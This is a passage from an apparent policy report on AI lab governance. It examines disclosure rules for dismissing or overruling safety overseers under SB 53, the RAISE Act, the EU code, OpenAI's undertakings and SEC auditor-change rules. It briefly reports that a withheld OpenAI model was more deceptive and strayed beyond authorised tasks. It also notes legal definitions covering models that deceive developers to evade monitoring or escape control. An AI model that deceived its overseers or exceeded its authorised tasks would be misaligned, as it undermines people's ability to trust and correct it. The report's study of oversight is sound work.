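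### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In the week the dismissals became public, OpenAI held back a major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped its plan to release the model in October. Jain said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

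OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market, and its head of safety explained the decision publicly. This is good evidence that safety tests at OpenAI can stop a product. It also counts against the simplest version of the researchers' complaint, that OpenAI puts its near-term interests before safety whenever they conflict. OpenAI has since said that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

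However, this doesn't show that an overseer won an argument. Public accounts don't describe anyone at OpenAI pressing to release the model, or specify whether the decision came from Jain, Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had both commercial and safety reasons for the delay. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

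This case helps to correct a bias in the record. Dismissed researchers write open letters, but a safety lead whose advice the company follows usually has nothing to announce, so anyone who judges a lab only by the removals and overrulings that become public will tend to underestimate how often its overseers succeed. A company can publicise those successes, as OpenAI did here, but it has less reason to publicise the advice it rejected.

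### Evidence from other companies

The closest parallel to the October dismissals is at Google. In December 2020, the company parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She replied with conditions for staying. Google treated her reply as a resignation and accepted it with immediate effect, but Gebru said Google had fired her.

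Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. As at OpenAI, the company cited information security, the researcher's supporters saw the dismissal as punishment for criticism, and outsiders could not inspect the evidence. Gebru and Mitchell worked mainly on bias and other social harms, but their job of pointing out problems with their employer's models was much like that of safety staff today.

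The best-known cases at Microsoft and Meta are reorganisations. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team was already down to about seven people, and Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set the rules. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. Both companies said they remained committed to the work. There is no public account in either case of the company ignoring a particular warning from the team, so these cases are weak evidence that either company was trying to escape oversight.

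The evidence is thinner still for Anthropic and xAI. A group of OpenAI's safety staff resigned around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which has since recruited others, including Schulman. Anthropic has also lost safety staff, including Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards and resigned in February 2026. He published a letter saying how hard he had found it to let values govern actions, but he named no decision that he had opposed. Most public complaints about safety at xAI come from former employees speaking anonymously, which makes the complaints difficult to weigh.

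The table sorts the main events by type and shows who first made each one public.

| Date | Company | Event | Type | First made public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Google | Departure of Gebru | Disputed: dismissal or resignation | Gebru |
| February 2021 | Google | Departure of Mitchell | Dismissal | Mitchell |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | End of ethics and society team | Layoffs | Platformer |
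| November 2023 | Meta | Break-up of Responsible AI team | Reorganisation | The Information |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | Departure of Aschenbrenner | Dismissal | The Information |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Departure of Leike | Resignation | Leike |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Transfer of Madry | Reassignment | The Information |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Departure of Brundage and end of his team | Resignation and reorganisation | Brundage |
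| Spring 2025 | OpenAI | Candela's move from Preparedness | Change of role | Candela |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Change to Preparedness team | Reorganisation; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Financial Times |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Departure of Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Dismissals | Wall Street Journal |

The company did not make the first announcement in any of these cases. Whether the public found out depended on a journalist finding a source, or on the departing person being willing to speak and well known enough to be heard. A junior researcher without a following could have had the same experience as Korbak without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

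OpenAI accounts for seven of the table's eleven rows, but this doesn't establish that it treats safety staff worse than its rivals do. It has had more safety teams to reorganise than most, reporters have watched it unusually closely since the board crisis, and its former employees have been freer to talk since it dropped its restrictive exit agreements. The table omits unreported removals, and there is no good way to estimate how many there have been at any of these companies.

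## What AI labs must already report

California, New York and the European Union require, or will soon require, large AI developers to publish or file safety documents. OpenAI has made further promises to two state attorneys general, and listed companies must report certain departures to the SEC. Most of these duties cover models, risks and procedures rather than the people who check them, so they reveal the removal or overruling of a safety overseer only in some circumstances.

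A duty to report applies to the company even if nobody inside wants to talk. With only a right to speak, which protects employees who choose to use it, outsiders learn nothing unless someone takes the risk of speaking.

### California's published frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons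 of mass destruction, certain crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control.

The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments before releasing a model. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to making companies report a removal. If a framework assigned a named safety team to approve risk assessments, dissolving the team would probably be a material change, and the company would have to explain it publicly. But the company could dismiss the team's head and appoint someone else without changing the framework.

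The value of this duty therefore depends on how much the company chose to write in its framework. SB 53 does not require a framework to name any person, team or committee, which gives companies a reason to leave them out.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared it with the company's Preparedness Framework and found that the newer framework omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging models' risks and safeguards. If that reading is right, OpenAI could bypass or dissolve the group without breaching the newer framework.

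SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban probably covers statements in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would risk violating it by continuing to tell the public that the advisory group assesses its models if the group had stopped doing so. But the ban applies only to what a company chooses to say, so a company that has said little about its overseers has few statements to correct.

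Overrulings are even harder to detect. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. If safety staff found a serious risk, an honest summary should mention it, but the company does not have to disclose that its head of safety opposed the release. The overruling might not break any rule either, since many frameworks could leave the final decision to the chief executive. If the framework did require the head of safety's consent, releasing the model without it could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to report their own violations.

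An independent auditor might have found such a violation. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. These include a model causing death through loss of control, or deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A dispute between a safety lead and a chief executive does not count as a critical safety incident, however serious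 its subject. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

SB 53 allows companies to redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A rule on removing overseers could use the same approach, although SB 53 does not separately allow redactions to protect the privacy of the person who left.

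### New York's power to ask for more

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It requires developers to publish the same kind of framework and to justify material changes within 30 days. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

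The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and three contact people with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. A company that had listed its head of safety as a contact would presumably have to update the statement after dismissing that person. But it would have to do so only because that person happened to be a contact, and the office will not publish the contacts' names.

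Section 1429 could matter much more because it lets the new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Its examples are information about past incidents, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office, but the list is explicitly open-ended, so New York could plausibly require reports on the removal of safety overseers without passing another law. If a lab objected that personnel decisions are too far from the Act's purpose, the office could answer that the Act already makes labs describe their internal governance, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a lab is following that description without knowing who has left.

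### Whether the state laws will last

Federal law could displace both state laws, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which included directions for possible lawsuits against states over what it called "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so opponents need a court ruling or an act of Congress to override the state laws.

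In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, in exchange for a federal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

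The state laws were still in place in early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard. In the meantime, the White House has preferred self-regulation. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a safety framework Trump set out in October.

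If the state laws were pre-empted, the public would lose few reports of removals, because those laws produce few. The larger losses would be New York's power to add a duty by regulation and, depending on the wording of the pre-emption, California's protections for staff.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and limit the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

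The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is considerably more specific than the American laws about who should oversee risk. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risk, and for checking that the controls work. The code presumes that a large company has done this properly if a board committee or other independent body oversees its risk management, an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it, and someone such as a head of internal audit reports to the board, or to another independent body, on whether that management is adequate.

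The company must describe this allocation in its framework and send the unredacted framework, and every update, to the European AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Each update must include a changelog saying what changed and why. A lab that abolished its risk committee, or gave the risk officer's job to the head of product, would therefore have to explain the change to a regulator. But the five days start when the company confirms its new framework, not when it makes the change, and the code sets no fixed deadline for most updates. As in California, replacing one risk officer with another might not require an update.

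The code also comes closer than the state laws to requiring disclosure of an overruling. Before or at release, a signatory must give the AI Office a report on the model that describes how the company decided to proceed, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days for the full report, but not for the company's reasons for proceeding.

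The code's weakness is that it doesn't mention objections from inside the company. A lab could truthfully write that its chief executive approved a release after considering the safety team's assessment, and omit that the team had advised against it. An official who suspected this would have to ask the lab. The code also requires signatories to assess their compliance with their own frameworks at least once a year and record any failures and the reasons for them. This assessment could well include an overruling, but the duty to notify the AI Office covers the framework and its updates, not the assessment.

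The EU AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the AI Office. The office could therefore receive useful information about the removal or overruling of a safety overseer while the public learned almost nothing.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI has duties that no other lab shares, because California and Delaware attached conditions to its 2025 restructuring. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) requires the OpenAI Foundation to give advance notice of any material change to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee. It also requires the Foundation and the company to have a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security matters. OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general that contract and any material amendment.

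These provisions would cover an attempt to abolish the committee or weaken its veto, including by quietly narrowing its mandate, which a rule limited to removals would miss. They are less useful if OpenAI keeps the committee's powers but changes its members. The memorandum names Zico Kolter as the committee's first chair and requires any chair to stay off the company's board, but it does not require notice if the Foundation replaces him. Certain other changes, such as a change in who controls the company or in the Foundation's right to appoint directors, require 21 days' written notice, but dismissing a director does not.

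Delaware's condition is broader and vaguer. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general will receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Removing most of the board, as happened in November 2023, would surely qualify. Removing one independent director might not, and dismissing a safety researcher almost certainly would not.

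Neither state requires OpenAI to report when the committee uses its veto, or when management rejects advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said he had met no pushback. This testimony is encouraging evidence that the committee has influence, but it became public only because of a lawsuit. Not For Private Gain pointed out that Kolter did not give the dates or the reasons.

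The company must also publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. The coalition urged OpenAI to include when and how the committee had used its powers, but the memorandum largely lets the company decide what to report. California's attorney general's office can also ask questions privately, since senior managers must be available to meet it every quarter.

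An attorney general can also compel answers. California subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026 while investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state sued OpenAI in mid-November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Such a case could reveal internal objections that labs have no duty to report. However, this one began only after a serious incident, and investigators have to know what to ask for.

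### Labs that file with the SEC

Stock market listings have changed the position of directors more than any AI law has. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have filed public reports with the SEC for years, and Anthropic joined them when it listed in November 2026. OpenAI had not listed by then but was reportedly planning an offering in 2027 or sooner. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX reportedly applied for its own listing that spring.

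A listed company must file a Form 8-K within four business days when a director leaves, and must give more detail if the director left because of a disagreement with the company. If Jay Kreps had resigned from Anthropic's board in December 2026 instead of May, Anthropic would have had to file one. It would not have had to file again during the months the seat stayed empty, because the SEC does not require a filing for a vacancy alone.

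The form also covers the departure of the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and any other executives whose pay the company itemises in its annual disclosures, who are mostly the best-paid. A head of safety's departure is covered only if that person is one of these executives. This is unlikely for the head of safety at an AI subsidiary of a company such as Alphabet, which has many highly paid executives.

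The duty also covers only directors of the company that files. Alphabet must report changes to its own board, but not to a safety council inside Google DeepMind, its AI subsidiary. Anthropic's trustees elect most of its directors but are not directors themselves, so this part of the form would not cover the dismissal of a trustee. If OpenAI's commercial company listed its shares, it would have to report changes to its own board, but not the removal of Kolter, the most powerful safety overseer at OpenAI, because he sits only on the Foundation's board.

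Listed companies must also avoid misleading investors. If Anthropic's prospectus or annual report described in detail a safety committee that the company had already disbanded, investors could argue that the description was false. But securities law does not generally require companies to announce every important event as it happens. A company that overruled its safety lead could usually stay silent about it, unless staying silent would make its other statements misleading.

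### When staff may speak for themselves

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that banned criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to protect employees who went public after other channels had failed.

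SB 53 protects employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which describes most safety leads and many members of safety teams. These employees may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has violated the Act. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting this or use a contract to prevent them from doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director whom the employee accuses.

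These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists, the general public or outside evaluators. This part of SB 53 would therefore not have protected Tomek Korbak's messages to METR, whatever they contained. Warnings that he or his colleagues gave their managers might have qualified, but only if they concerned a danger or violation of the kind the Act describes. Outside directors and Anthropic's trustees are probably not covered, because they aren't employees.

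A lawsuit under SB 53 could reveal why a company dismissed an employee. The employee must first show that protected speech contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A general claim that the employee broke company policies would hardly be enough. But the employee has to be willing to sue, and a settlement could keep the evidence private. From January 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual summary of employees' reports with identifying details removed, so readers may learn that employees have raised warnings but not which lab they concern.

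Whistleblower protection elsewhere is uneven. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Polk notes. The EU code treats a policy against retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture, and the EU's whistleblower directive provides separate protections. In the United States, federal securities law protects employees who report suspected securities violations to the SEC, but a dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation.

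A federal bill would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers to regulators, to Congress or within the company, even if the conduct broke no existing law. Workers dismissed for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay. However, the bill would not require labs to report that they had dismissed someone.

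### How the duties apply to four events

The table shows whether each rule would make a company report a removal or an overruling. The last row concerns what staff may report on their own initiative. Only the SEC's rule clearly requires a public report of any of these events, and it covers only directors and certain top executives.

| Rule | Director removed | Safety lead dismissed | Safety team dissolved | Objection overruled |
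|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No, unless the published framework changes | Publicly within 30 days, if it materially changes the framework | No; risk findings published, but not dissent |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | As SB 53; a new confidential filing if the lead was a listed contact | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| EU code, for signatories | To the AI Office, if responsibilities in the framework change | To the AI Office, if responsibilities in the framework change | To the AI Office, if responsibilities in the framework change | Partly; the AI Office learns how the company decided, but not necessarily who objected |
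| OpenAI's undertakings | Possibly, to Delaware | No | No for staff teams; advance notice if the Safety and Security Committee loses authority | No |
| SEC's Form 8-K, for listed companies | Publicly within four business days | Only if the lead is one of the specified top executives | No | No |
| *Right of safety staff to speak under SB 53* | *May tell the attorney general if it reveals a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act* | *Same* | *Same* | *Same* |

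## How US companies report a change of auditor

Form 8-K has a separate item for the departure of a company's auditor, the outside accounting firm that checks whether its financial statements follow accepted standards. The SEC has expanded this requirement several times since the early 1970s, partly because companies kept finding ways around it.

### Why a company can dismiss its own auditor

Federal law requires public companies to have their accounts independently audited but lets each company choose its own auditor. Rietberg (1988), in *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, called this an inherent conflict of interest, because a company could replace its auditor at any time, for almost any reason or none.

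Companies want an unqualified opinion, meaning the auditor found the accounts fairly presented. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a specific problem, an adverse opinion means the accounts are not fairly presented, and in a disclaimer the auditor declines to reach a conclusion. The SEC generally accepts only unqualified opinions, so an auditor that refuses to give one has something close to a veto. A company can't overrule its auditor, much as OpenAI can't overrule its Safety and Security Committee, but it can look for a different auditor.

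In 1985 the SEC defined opinion shopping as changing auditors to find one willing to apply accounting principles "in a manner which frustrates the reporting of the true economic substance" of events. Rietberg's example is a manufacturer that wants to keep heavy research spending out of its accounts. It sets up a subsidiary, sells the subsidiary's shares to outsiders and lends it the research money, but still dominates its board. The auditor insists on combining the two companies' accounts, so the manufacturer switches to a firm that is willing to keep them separate.

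Most companies change auditors for more ordinary reasons. About 70% of the companies that switched in 1984 cited lower fees and better service, and mergers accounted for a fifth of that year's changes. But Rietberg suspected that the visible cases of opinion shopping understated the problem, because an auditor who fears losing a client may give way and keep the job. A rule that requires disclosure only when an auditor leaves would miss those cases.

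The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. Most companies also ask shareholders to ratify the choice, although US law does not require it, according to Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026). The company therefore still chooses its own auditor, but the managers who prepare its accounts no longer make the decision.

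### The trigger and the deadline

Item 4.01 of Form 8-K sets the deadline for reporting a change of auditor. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's *Subpart 229.300*, sets out what the company must disclose.

A company must make disclosures when it dismisses its main auditor, or when that auditor resigns or declines to stand for re-election. The same duty covers the auditor of a significant subsidiary if the main auditor expressly relied on that auditor's work. Resignations and dismissals lead to the same disclosures, so a company gains little by pressing its auditor to resign.

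The company has four business days to file and cannot wait for its next quarterly or annual report. Hiring a new auditor requires a separate report, though one form can cover both events if the company meets both deadlines. If the outgoing auditor stays to finish the current audit, the company must still report the decision at once, then file an amended form within four business days of the auditor's departure. The amended form must cover any disagreements up to that date. According to Debevoise, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq generally require advance notice of the announcement.

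### What the company must disclose

The filing must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed, and when. In *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, the law firm Cooley advises companies to use these words rather than vague ones such as "parted ways". The company must also say whether its audit committee, or the full board if it has none, recommended or approved the change.

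The company must then disclose any modified opinion from the past two years and describe the problem behind it. This covers adverse opinions, disclaimers, and warnings about uncertainty, audit scope or accounting principles. Readers can see whether the company dismissed an auditor that had recently criticised its accounts.

The main requirement is that the company disclose disagreements with the departing auditor over accounting, financial disclosure or the conduct of the audit. A disagreement counts if, left unresolved, it "would have caused [the auditor] to make reference to the subject matter" in its report. The requirement covers the company's last two financial years and the current year up to the auditor's departure. The company must report disagreements whether or not they were resolved, so it cannot avoid disclosure by conceding the point and then dismissing the auditor.

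Under Item 304's instructions, companies must interpret "disagreements" broadly, to include any difference of opinion, even without an argument. An oral statement from the partner in charge of the audit is generally enough, so companies can't avoid disclosure by keeping objections off paper. However, the dispute must have reached the people responsible for the accounts and the audit report, and early differences that disappeared once both sides had the full facts do not count.

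For each disagreement with the old auditor, the company must describe the subject and state whether the audit committee or board discussed it with that auditor. The company must also say whether it has allowed the old auditor to fully answer the new auditor's questions about it, and explain any limits.

This test works because every audit ends in a report with a fairly standard form, so both sides can judge whether a dispute would have changed it. Many safety overseers produce no comparable report, so a rule for AI labs would need another way to separate serious objections from everyday differences of opinion.

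Some warnings count even if the company never disputed them. Item 304 calls these "reportable events":

- The auditor told the company that it lacked the internal controls needed to produce reliable accounts.
- The auditor told the company that it could no longer rely on management's statements, or was unwilling to be associated with management's accounts.
- The auditor said that it needed to expand the audit significantly, or had found information that could undermine the accounts if investigated further, but did not do the extra work, for example because it left.
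- The auditor told the company that it had found information materially affecting the reliability of past or forthcoming accounts, and nobody had resolved the issue to its satisfaction by the time it left.

The warning about management's statements most resembles Helen Toner's complaint about Sam Altman in 2023. A rule limited to disagreements over specific decisions might not have covered that complaint.

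The company must also disclose certain consultations it had with the new auditor before hiring the firm. These include advice on how to account for a particular transaction or what opinion the firm might give, if the advice was in writing or was an important factor in the company's decision. They also include any discussion of a matter that had already caused a disagreement or reportable event with the old auditor. The company must describe the new auditor's views and say whether it consulted the old auditor on the same issues. If it did, it must summarize the old auditor's views. It must also let the new auditor review this disclosure and add a letter.

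Finally, the company must show the old auditor its disclosures no later than the day it files them. It must also ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether it agrees with them and, if not, where it disagrees. If the letter is not ready when the company files its disclosures, the company must ask the auditor to send it soon enough to be filed within ten business days, and must file it within two business days of receiving it. The auditor can first send an interim letter describing its main concerns.

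The company has to request this response letter, but Item 304 does not require the auditor to write one. If the auditor declines, SEC staff guidance tells the company to say so on the form. Under a similar rule for AI labs, if an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one kept a dismissed overseer from writing, readers would at least know that the overseer had not responded, though not why.

Some duties continue after the auditor has left. In the year of the change or the year after, the company may treat a transaction like the disputed one differently from how the old auditor apparently would have. If the amounts are material, the company must state how the old auditor's method would have affected its accounts.

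### A routine filing and a contested one

Many filings contain very little. The legal training organisation PLI reproduces part of one from September 2008, in which a company reported that its audit committee had engaged PricewaterhouseCoopers and that it had not consulted the firm beforehand on any matter covered by Item 304. PLI called this a "very straightforward auditor change", with no disagreements or reportable events. In such cases the old auditor's response letter is usually a sentence or two agreeing with the company's statements about it. A reader learns that neither side reports a dispute, but not why the company wanted a new auditor.

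Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI data centres, reported on 30 October 2024 that its auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned four business days earlier, on 24 October, during its first audit of the company. The filing quoted the resignation letter, in which the firm said it could no longer rely on representations from management and the audit committee, and was unwilling to be associated with the financial statements management had prepared. This wording closely follows Item 304's description of a reportable event.

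The company disclosed that Ernst & Young had raised concerns in July about governance and internal controls, and said it disagreed with the auditor's decision to resign. Item 304 also required the company to ask Ernst & Young whether this account was correct, although the quotations had already made much of the auditor's position public. The company's shares fell by about a third that day.

The filing gave investors a specific, serious warning within days, which OpenAI's staff and investors did not get in November 2023. It did not establish whether the departing auditor or the company was right. A special committee of Super Micro's board reported in December that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board. The company's next auditor, BDO, gave an unqualified opinion on the accounts but an adverse one on internal controls.

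### Whether the company must give a reason

Item 304 requires a company that dismisses its auditor to disclose the dismissal, the date, any disagreements and any reportable events, but not the reason for the dismissal. If a company dismissed its auditor a week after a serious dispute, it would have to report the dispute but not say whether the dispute was the reason.

The regulation does not require companies to give a reason for the change, though some SEC guidance can seem to imply that it does. A 2008 staff interpretation describes the response letter as covering the company's statements "concerning the reasons for the change". Staff guidance cannot add a requirement that the regulation lacks, and the phrase makes sense if it refers to companies that volunteer a reason. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* describes one narrow exception. If the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board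 (PCAOB), which regulates audit firms, has revoked the old auditor's registration, the company should say so.

In practice, most companies don't say why they changed auditors. The Treasury Department's *Second Draft Report of the Advisory Committee on the Auditing Profession* (2008) cited research by the investment adviser Glass Lewis on more than 1,300 auditor changes in 2006. Companies gave no reason for about 70% of them. *Is There Transparency In Auditor Change Disclosures?* likewise found that the filings generally reveal little or nothing about why companies change auditors.

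### How the SEC closed loopholes

By 1974 companies had to report a change of auditor, but they could still dismiss an auditor over a disputed accounting method and adopt the new auditor's looser one. The SEC's chief accountant, John Burton, thought this was the most common motive for changes that followed a disagreement, according to an internal memo by Seamons (1974), in *Disclosure of Auditor-Client Relationships*. Burton proposed that a footnote in the company's later accounts should show the result under the old auditor's method. The footnote would remove much of the benefit of switching, and Burton expected the threat of it alone to deter most companies.

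The SEC's corporate finance staff were uneasy because the proposals seemed designed to change the relationship between companies and auditors, not just to inform investors. Burton readily admitted that they were. The same objection could apply to a rule for AI labs that was meant partly as a deterrent. The SEC adopted a set of amendments that December, and a version of Burton's footnote survives in Item 304's requirement about later transactions.

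After further changes to the disagreement rules in 1976, the SEC proposed that companies disclose why they had dismissed an auditor and whether the board or audit committee had approved the decision. The final rule, in 1978, required companies to disclose whether the decision had been approved, but not why they had dismissed the auditor. If managers dismissed an auditor without the directors' approval, the filing would now reveal it.

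By the mid-1980s the SEC believed that opinion shopping was increasing. A survey had found that 75% more companies changed auditors in 1984 than in 1981, and 19% of those that switched during the period had recently received some form of qualified opinion. These figures are only suggestive, because competition on fees was also intensifying and none of the companies gave a qualified opinion as its reason for switching.

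Two enforcement cases gave clearer evidence. In April 1985 the SEC alleged that Broadview Financial Corporation had overstated its revenue and net income by about $4 million. Besides its original auditor, Broadview had approached four of the eight largest accounting firms before it found a firm that agreed with its accounting treatment. The company restated its accounts without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC threatened to prosecute the new auditors but took no action against them.

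The SEC was tougher in the other case, *In re Wade* (1984), in which two savings and loan companies had replaced their auditors with a firm that let them improperly defer losses. The SEC barred two of the firm's partners for three years from any involvement with companies that might file with it, and prohibited a third from auditing or advising public companies at all.

The SEC asked for public comment on opinion shopping in July 1985. Rietberg reports that it was concerned that companies and auditors were reading "disagreements" too narrowly. A company could plausibly claim to have had no disagreement if its auditor had only issued a warning, or if the two had never openly argued. The SEC responded with the 1988 amendments, which contain the broad definition of disagreements, the list of reportable events and the requirement to disclose consultations with the new auditor.

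The consultation rule would still have revealed only part of what Broadview did. It covers advice from the firm a company eventually hires, so Broadview would not have had to disclose that other firms had turned it down, which was arguably the most telling fact in the case.

Edmund Coulson, the next SEC chief accountant to take up the subject, was concerned that a company might not file the report or the auditor's letter at all. Coulson (1988), in *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants*, told the SEC's chairman that he had asked the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, to make auditors alert the SEC when a company failed to file. The AICPA was willing to consider having its members report every termination, but AICPA (1988) opposed selective reports and any duty to describe the circumstances. Its lawyers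 warned that a former client could sue an auditor for defamation for filing a report, and that shareholders could sue an auditor for not filing one.

Under the PCAOB's *Form 3 Reportable Events*, an audit firm must report its resignation or dismissal within 30 days if the company has failed to file the required Form 8-K. The AI equivalent would be to let a dismissed overseer notify the regulator directly, so that a lab could not keep a removal secret by breaking the disclosure rule.

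The SEC last amended Item 304 in March 1989, when it shortened the deadlines. It gave companies five business days to report a change, down from 15 days, and cut this to four business days in 2004.

### The 2008 recommendation

In 2008, the Treasury's advisory committee, co-chaired by former SEC chairman Arthur Levitt and former SEC chief accountant Donald Nicolaisen, revived the idea of requiring companies to give reasons for changing auditors. It proposed that companies state the reason for every change in plain English, disclose whether the audit committee agreed with the stated reason, and ask the departing auditor whether it was accurate. Supporters argued that audit committees would choose auditors more carefully if they had to explain their decisions.

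Two large accounting firms objected. Ernst & Young predicted "boilerplate disclosure that is of little benefit to investors" and suggested adding to the list of objective criteria instead. BDO Seidman said auditors would have no basis for agreeing or disagreeing with management's explanation for dismissing them.

BDO's point is hard to answer. An auditor knows whether it had a dispute with the company, but it can only guess whether the dispute led to its dismissal. A dismissed safety lead would often be in the same position. Ernst & Young's prediction is also plausible, because many companies could truthfully cite fees. Still, requiring companies to give a reason might have some value even if the auditor couldn't confirm it, because a company that gave a false reason would risk liability for misleading investors, a risk it doesn't run by saying nothing.

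The full committee approved the recommendation that autumn, as the Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Advisory Committee Approves Recommendations* (2008) reported. The SEC never adopted it, and Item 304 still doesn't require companies to give a reason.

### The British and European alternatives

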